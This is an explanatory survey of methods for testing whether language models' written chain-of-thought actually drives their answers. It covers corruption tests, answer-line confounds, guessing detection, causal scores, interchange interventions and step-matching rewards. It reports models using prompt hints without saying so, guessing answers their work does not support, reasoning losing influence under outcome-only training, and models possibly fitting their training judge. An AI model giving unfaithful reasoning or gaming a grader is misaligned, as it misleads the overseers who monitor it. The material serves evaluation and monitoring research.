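In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut short a model's written reasoning, added a mistake to it, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then had the model answer. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

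Changing the prompt can reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out. Researchers can also change the reasoning itself to find steps that don't affect the answer. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the first test to models trained to reason at length. The researchers put hints in the prompts and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

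Some newer tests look at individual steps. As *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out, a test of the whole chain doesn't show how much the model depends on each step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one step at a time and counts a step as necessary if the answer changes. By this measure, 37% of steps were necessary for a MiniMax model, compared with 91% for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K.

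The lower figure doesn't mean that 63% of the steps had no effect on the answer. If three steps convey the same information, the model can do without any one of them, so none counts as necessary. The model may also fill in a missing step. The result also depends on the test used. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

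### Tests an evaluator can run

Suppose the model's solution reads "The gcd is 1. The lcm is the product divided by the gcd. 20 × 17 = 340. The answer is 340." The evaluator gives the model this solution without the last sentence and asks for the answer.

| Test | Change | Expected result if the model relies on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | Ask for the answer immediately | Right less often |
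| Cut short | Stop after "The gcd is 1" | Right less often |
| Remove a step | Delete "20 × 17 = 340" | Right less often |
| Change a step | Write "20 × 17 = 360" | Answers 360 |
| Harmless edit | Write "17 × 20 = 340" | Still answers 340 |

The last two rows follow the design in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which changes one intermediate value and uses a program to compute what the answer should become. An answer of 360 is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage to the text could confuse a model, but only a model that uses the changed value is likely to answer 360. The harmless edit shows whether editing alone changes the answer.

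A model that still answers 340 after the change may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. An evaluator can ask the model to continue the solution instead of answering immediately, to see whether it mentions the error. It also helps to use problems that the model can't solve without writing out steps. A capable model would probably pass the "no steps" test on the card and envelope question, and most changes to the written steps would then not change its answer.

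### When the test finds only the stated answer

These tests can mislead if the solution still contains the final answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted different parts of GSM8K solutions, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. When Garcia removed only the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by just 4 points, which suggests that most of the original drop came from changing the stated answer rather than the reasoning near the end.

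In another experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the stated answer separately. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer.

| Steps | Stated answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | right | 95% | 99% |
| right | wrong | 40% | 35% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line affected accuracy far more than the steps did, although correct steps partly offset a wrong answer line. The answer line has less effect in larger models. When the steps were correct but the answer line was wrong, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 answered correctly 39% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 94% of the time.

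The main experiments used solutions from the benchmark, so they show how a model processes a finished solution, which may differ from how it uses steps while writing its own. In separate tests where models wrote their own solutions, Garcia found that they had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. The main results are therefore better evidence of a flaw in the test than of unfaithful reasoning.

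Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. In one version, Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence prevented most of these errors. Garcia recommends measuring accuracy on the question alone, checking where the solution states its answer, and corrupting every part of the solution before drawing conclusions about any one part.

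### Late jumps in the chance of success

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and asks how much each part helps. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there. They estimate it by having the model complete the chain 128 times:

potential = completions with the right answer / 128

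If the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after a step, that step got the model past a point where it usually fails. If the potential stays flat, either the model could already produce the step reliably or the step didn't help. A step that doesn't raise the potential may still be necessary, such as a long multiplication that the model always gets right but has to write out.

The researchers divided each chain into 20 parts and looked for late jumps, where the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point but the final answer was right. They counted these among correct chains and left out problems that the model always solved.

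| Model | Late jumps on AIME 2024 | Late jumps on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0.9% |

Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all of these jumps to guessing. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B produced a long solution that made no progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, along with a statement that its earlier work didn't support that answer.

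Such guesses can inflate pass@k. When the researchers flagged late jumps on AIME 2025, the corrected pass@k curves for the two Qwen2.5 models were well below the original ones. Unlike CoT-Pass@k, this correction doesn't need a judge, but with 128 completions at each of 20 points, it takes over a thousand times as many tokens as the original chain.

A late jump in potential doesn't prove that the model guessed. On a problem about a walk with a stop at a coffee shop, the potential rose little while a small Qwen2.5 model solved the equations for the walking speed. Most of the rise came when the model used that speed to find the time spent in the shop, which a person would find easier than solving the equations. A last calculation that is difficult for the model can therefore look like a guess, so someone should read a sample of the flagged chains.

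The study also found that weaker models, given as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's chain, solved problems they had previously failed. For example, Qwen3-0.6B improved when given the beginnings of solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different company. This shows that the text contains information a model can use, but not that the stronger model relied on it.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

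Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn necessity and sufficiency into scores. For Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), they cut the chain after each token and measure how likely the model is to give its original answer. If pₖ is that probability after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

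JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the original answer and any other answer. Suppose we cut a solution at three points, and the probability of answering 340 is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. With base-2 logarithms, the divergences are 0.53, 0.53 and 0, so CIR is 0.35. If the probability is 0.9 at all three points, CIR is 0, which suggests that the model had its answer before it wrote the steps.

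A high CIR is harder to interpret because it shows only that the answer depends on something in the chain, which may be just a stated guess. If a chain contains irrelevant text and then states a guess, the answer becomes likely only at the end, so CIR can be high.

Yu and colleagues measure Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) by removing the final answer from the chain and giving the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which answers twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. "The gcd is 1, so multiply 20 by 17" would probably get 1, while "find the least common multiple of the pack sizes" would get 0, because the sizes are given only in the question. The researchers call the score permissive because a chain can get 1 even if it omits a necessary step.

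Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1.

To check whether the model needed its reasoning, the researchers trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote out its reasoning was on average 5 points less accurate than the other copy. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This supports reading low scores as a sign that the written reasoning contributed little. However, the main results come from a small model, and many of the tasks were puzzles such as rotating a grid of numbers.

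### Solving hard problems without visible reasoning

The UK's AI Security Institute found in its pre-release tests of models that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). One finding, reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing out any working. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and to some changes in model architecture.

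This widens the range of problems on which models could ignore the steps they write, though it doesn't show that they do. This year's models may not need written steps on a benchmark where last year's did, so an evaluator who wants to infer a model's method from its steps should repeat the "no steps" test for each new model.

### Comparing the computation with an algorithm

The most direct approach is to compare the network's internal computation with a reference algorithm. For the card and envelope question, the algorithm could have three variables:

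P = a × b

g = gcd(a, b)

answer = P / g

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2021. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another.

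Suppose we think a particular group of activations (numbers the network computes internally) represents g. We run the model on packs of 6 and 4, for which g is 2, and record those activations. We then run it on packs of 20 and 17, and replace the same activations with the recorded ones. With P = 340 and g = 2, the algorithm predicts an answer of 170.

An output of 170 would be strong evidence, because it isn't the right answer to either question. If the model had recalled 340, it would probably still answer 340. If the activations represented the final answer instead of g, the model would answer 12, the least common multiple of 6 and 4. The evaluator repeats this for many pairs of questions and reports how often the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The two questions in each pair need different values of g, because copying a 1 over a 1 should change nothing.

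A match shows that these activations play the role of g on the questions tested. The network could have found g by Euclid's algorithm, by comparing prime factors or from memory, and a match doesn't show which. To test for Euclid's algorithm, the evaluator would also have to find activations for the remainders and check that changing each one has the predicted effect on the rest of the calculation.

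This is hard to do for large models. The evaluator needs access to the model's internals and a precise algorithm for the task, and few open-ended tasks have one. A variable may be spread over many activations, and the number of possible groups of activations is enormous. A very flexible search can find a match that reflects the search more than the network, so the evaluator should confirm any match on new questions. Written reasoning adds another difficulty, because a model that has already written "the gcd is 1" can read the value from the text even after the evaluator changes the activations.

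*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies a related test to written reasoning. It changes the model's internal states so that they should produce a known target answer, then checks whether the model gives that answer. It also runs an ordinary faithfulness test on the same questions by editing the text. Evaluators who can only edit text could use such comparisons to learn how far to trust their results.

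### Step matching as a training reward

Besides measuring a model's steps, developers can reward the model for writing them, as *DRT* does. It trains an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model for text and images, to write short, structured solutions. GPT-5.1 wrote and checked the reference steps, and a larger Qwen model judges whether the trained model's steps match them.

The reward has three parts. The format part gives 0.1 for the required structure or −1 for a broken one, and deducts up to 0.25 for wordy segments. The other two parts are

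main = (1 − 0.5h) × 0.9 if the answer is right, and (1 − 0.5h) × 0.8c if it is wrong

bonus = 0.3 × c × u + 0.12 × c × d × e

Here c is step recall, and h is the share of matched steps that rely on invented values or unsupported assumptions. The term u is the number of useful steps divided by the number of reference steps, and e is the number of valid extra steps, such as checks, divided by 4. Neither u nor e can exceed 1, so a model can't raise its reward indefinitely by adding steps. The difficulty factor d is 0 for problems with short references and rises to 1 for longer ones.

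For the four-step card and envelope reference, d is 0. If no matched step relies on an invented value, and the judge counts at least four useful steps in the search, the rewards are:

| Solution | Format | Main | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four reference steps, answer 340 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Search, answer 340 (one step matches) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 1.075 |
| Two reference steps, then 20 × 17 = 360 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.575 |

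A right answer adds more to the reward than matching steps do. But the training method, GRPO, compares 16 attempts at the same question. When all of them are right, the main part of the reward differs only through h, so the bonus largely decides which attempts training favours. As the model becomes more accurate, training increasingly favours solutions that resemble the reference, even when another method is just as valid.

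Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 64.5% when the reward covered only format and the final answer. It rose to 66.1% with the main reward above, and to 67.2% with the bonus added. The original model scored 65.9% but used over five times as many tokens as the final version. The step rewards helped less when the model started from ordinary long reasoning, raising accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.1%.

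The researchers also checked whether the model was adapting to the particular judge used in training. They had GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash rescore solutions from the beginning, middle and end of training. The average reward from the training judge rose by 0.32, while the rewards from the other two rose by 0.27. *DRT* calls the differences minor, and the judges agreed closely on which solutions were better. Still, the improvement was about a sixth smaller under the other judges, as one would expect if the model had partly adapted to its training judge.

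*DRT* also uses the word "faithfulness", but to mean that each step follows from the problem or from accepted facts. Its experiments measure accuracy, length and the quality of the written steps, but don't establish whether the model's answers depend on those steps.

The reward can't show whether the written steps produced the answer, because it depends only on the text and the answer. A model gets a reward of 1.3 whether it works through the four steps or recalls 340 and writes the same steps around it. If it can already solve a problem without written working, learning to add the expected steps may be easier than learning to rely on them.

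Yu and colleagues found that training a model only on answers can make it more accurate while its written reasoning loses influence. But on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero, they first trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Learning to write good steps therefore made the answers depend more on the steps, at least on tasks that the model had previously done poorly. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both scores, with similar accuracy. Neither experiment rewarded matches with a reference, so the effect of *DRT*'s reward on this dependence remains untested.

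Rewarding steps can also reinforce wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained to score individual steps. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. The paper's training method reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69% to 47%.

They also show why these mistakes matter when a grader selects among many solutions. If a share p of the solutions are sound, and the grader accepts all of those and a share α of the unsound ones, then the chance that an accepted solution is sound is

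p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, this is 45%, and generating more solutions doesn't raise it. A judge with reference steps, as in *DRT*, may make fewer such mistakes, but the same formula applies to those that remain.

An evaluator can test whether training a model on step matching makes its answers depend more on its written steps. Before and after training, the evaluator changes steps in the model's reasoning on problems outside the training set and checks whether the answers follow the changes. If step recall rises but the answers follow changed steps no more often than before, the model has learned to write more of the reference steps without relying on them more. The evaluator should keep this test out of the reward, because a model trained to pass it could learn to copy any number in its reasoning, even one it should have corrected.
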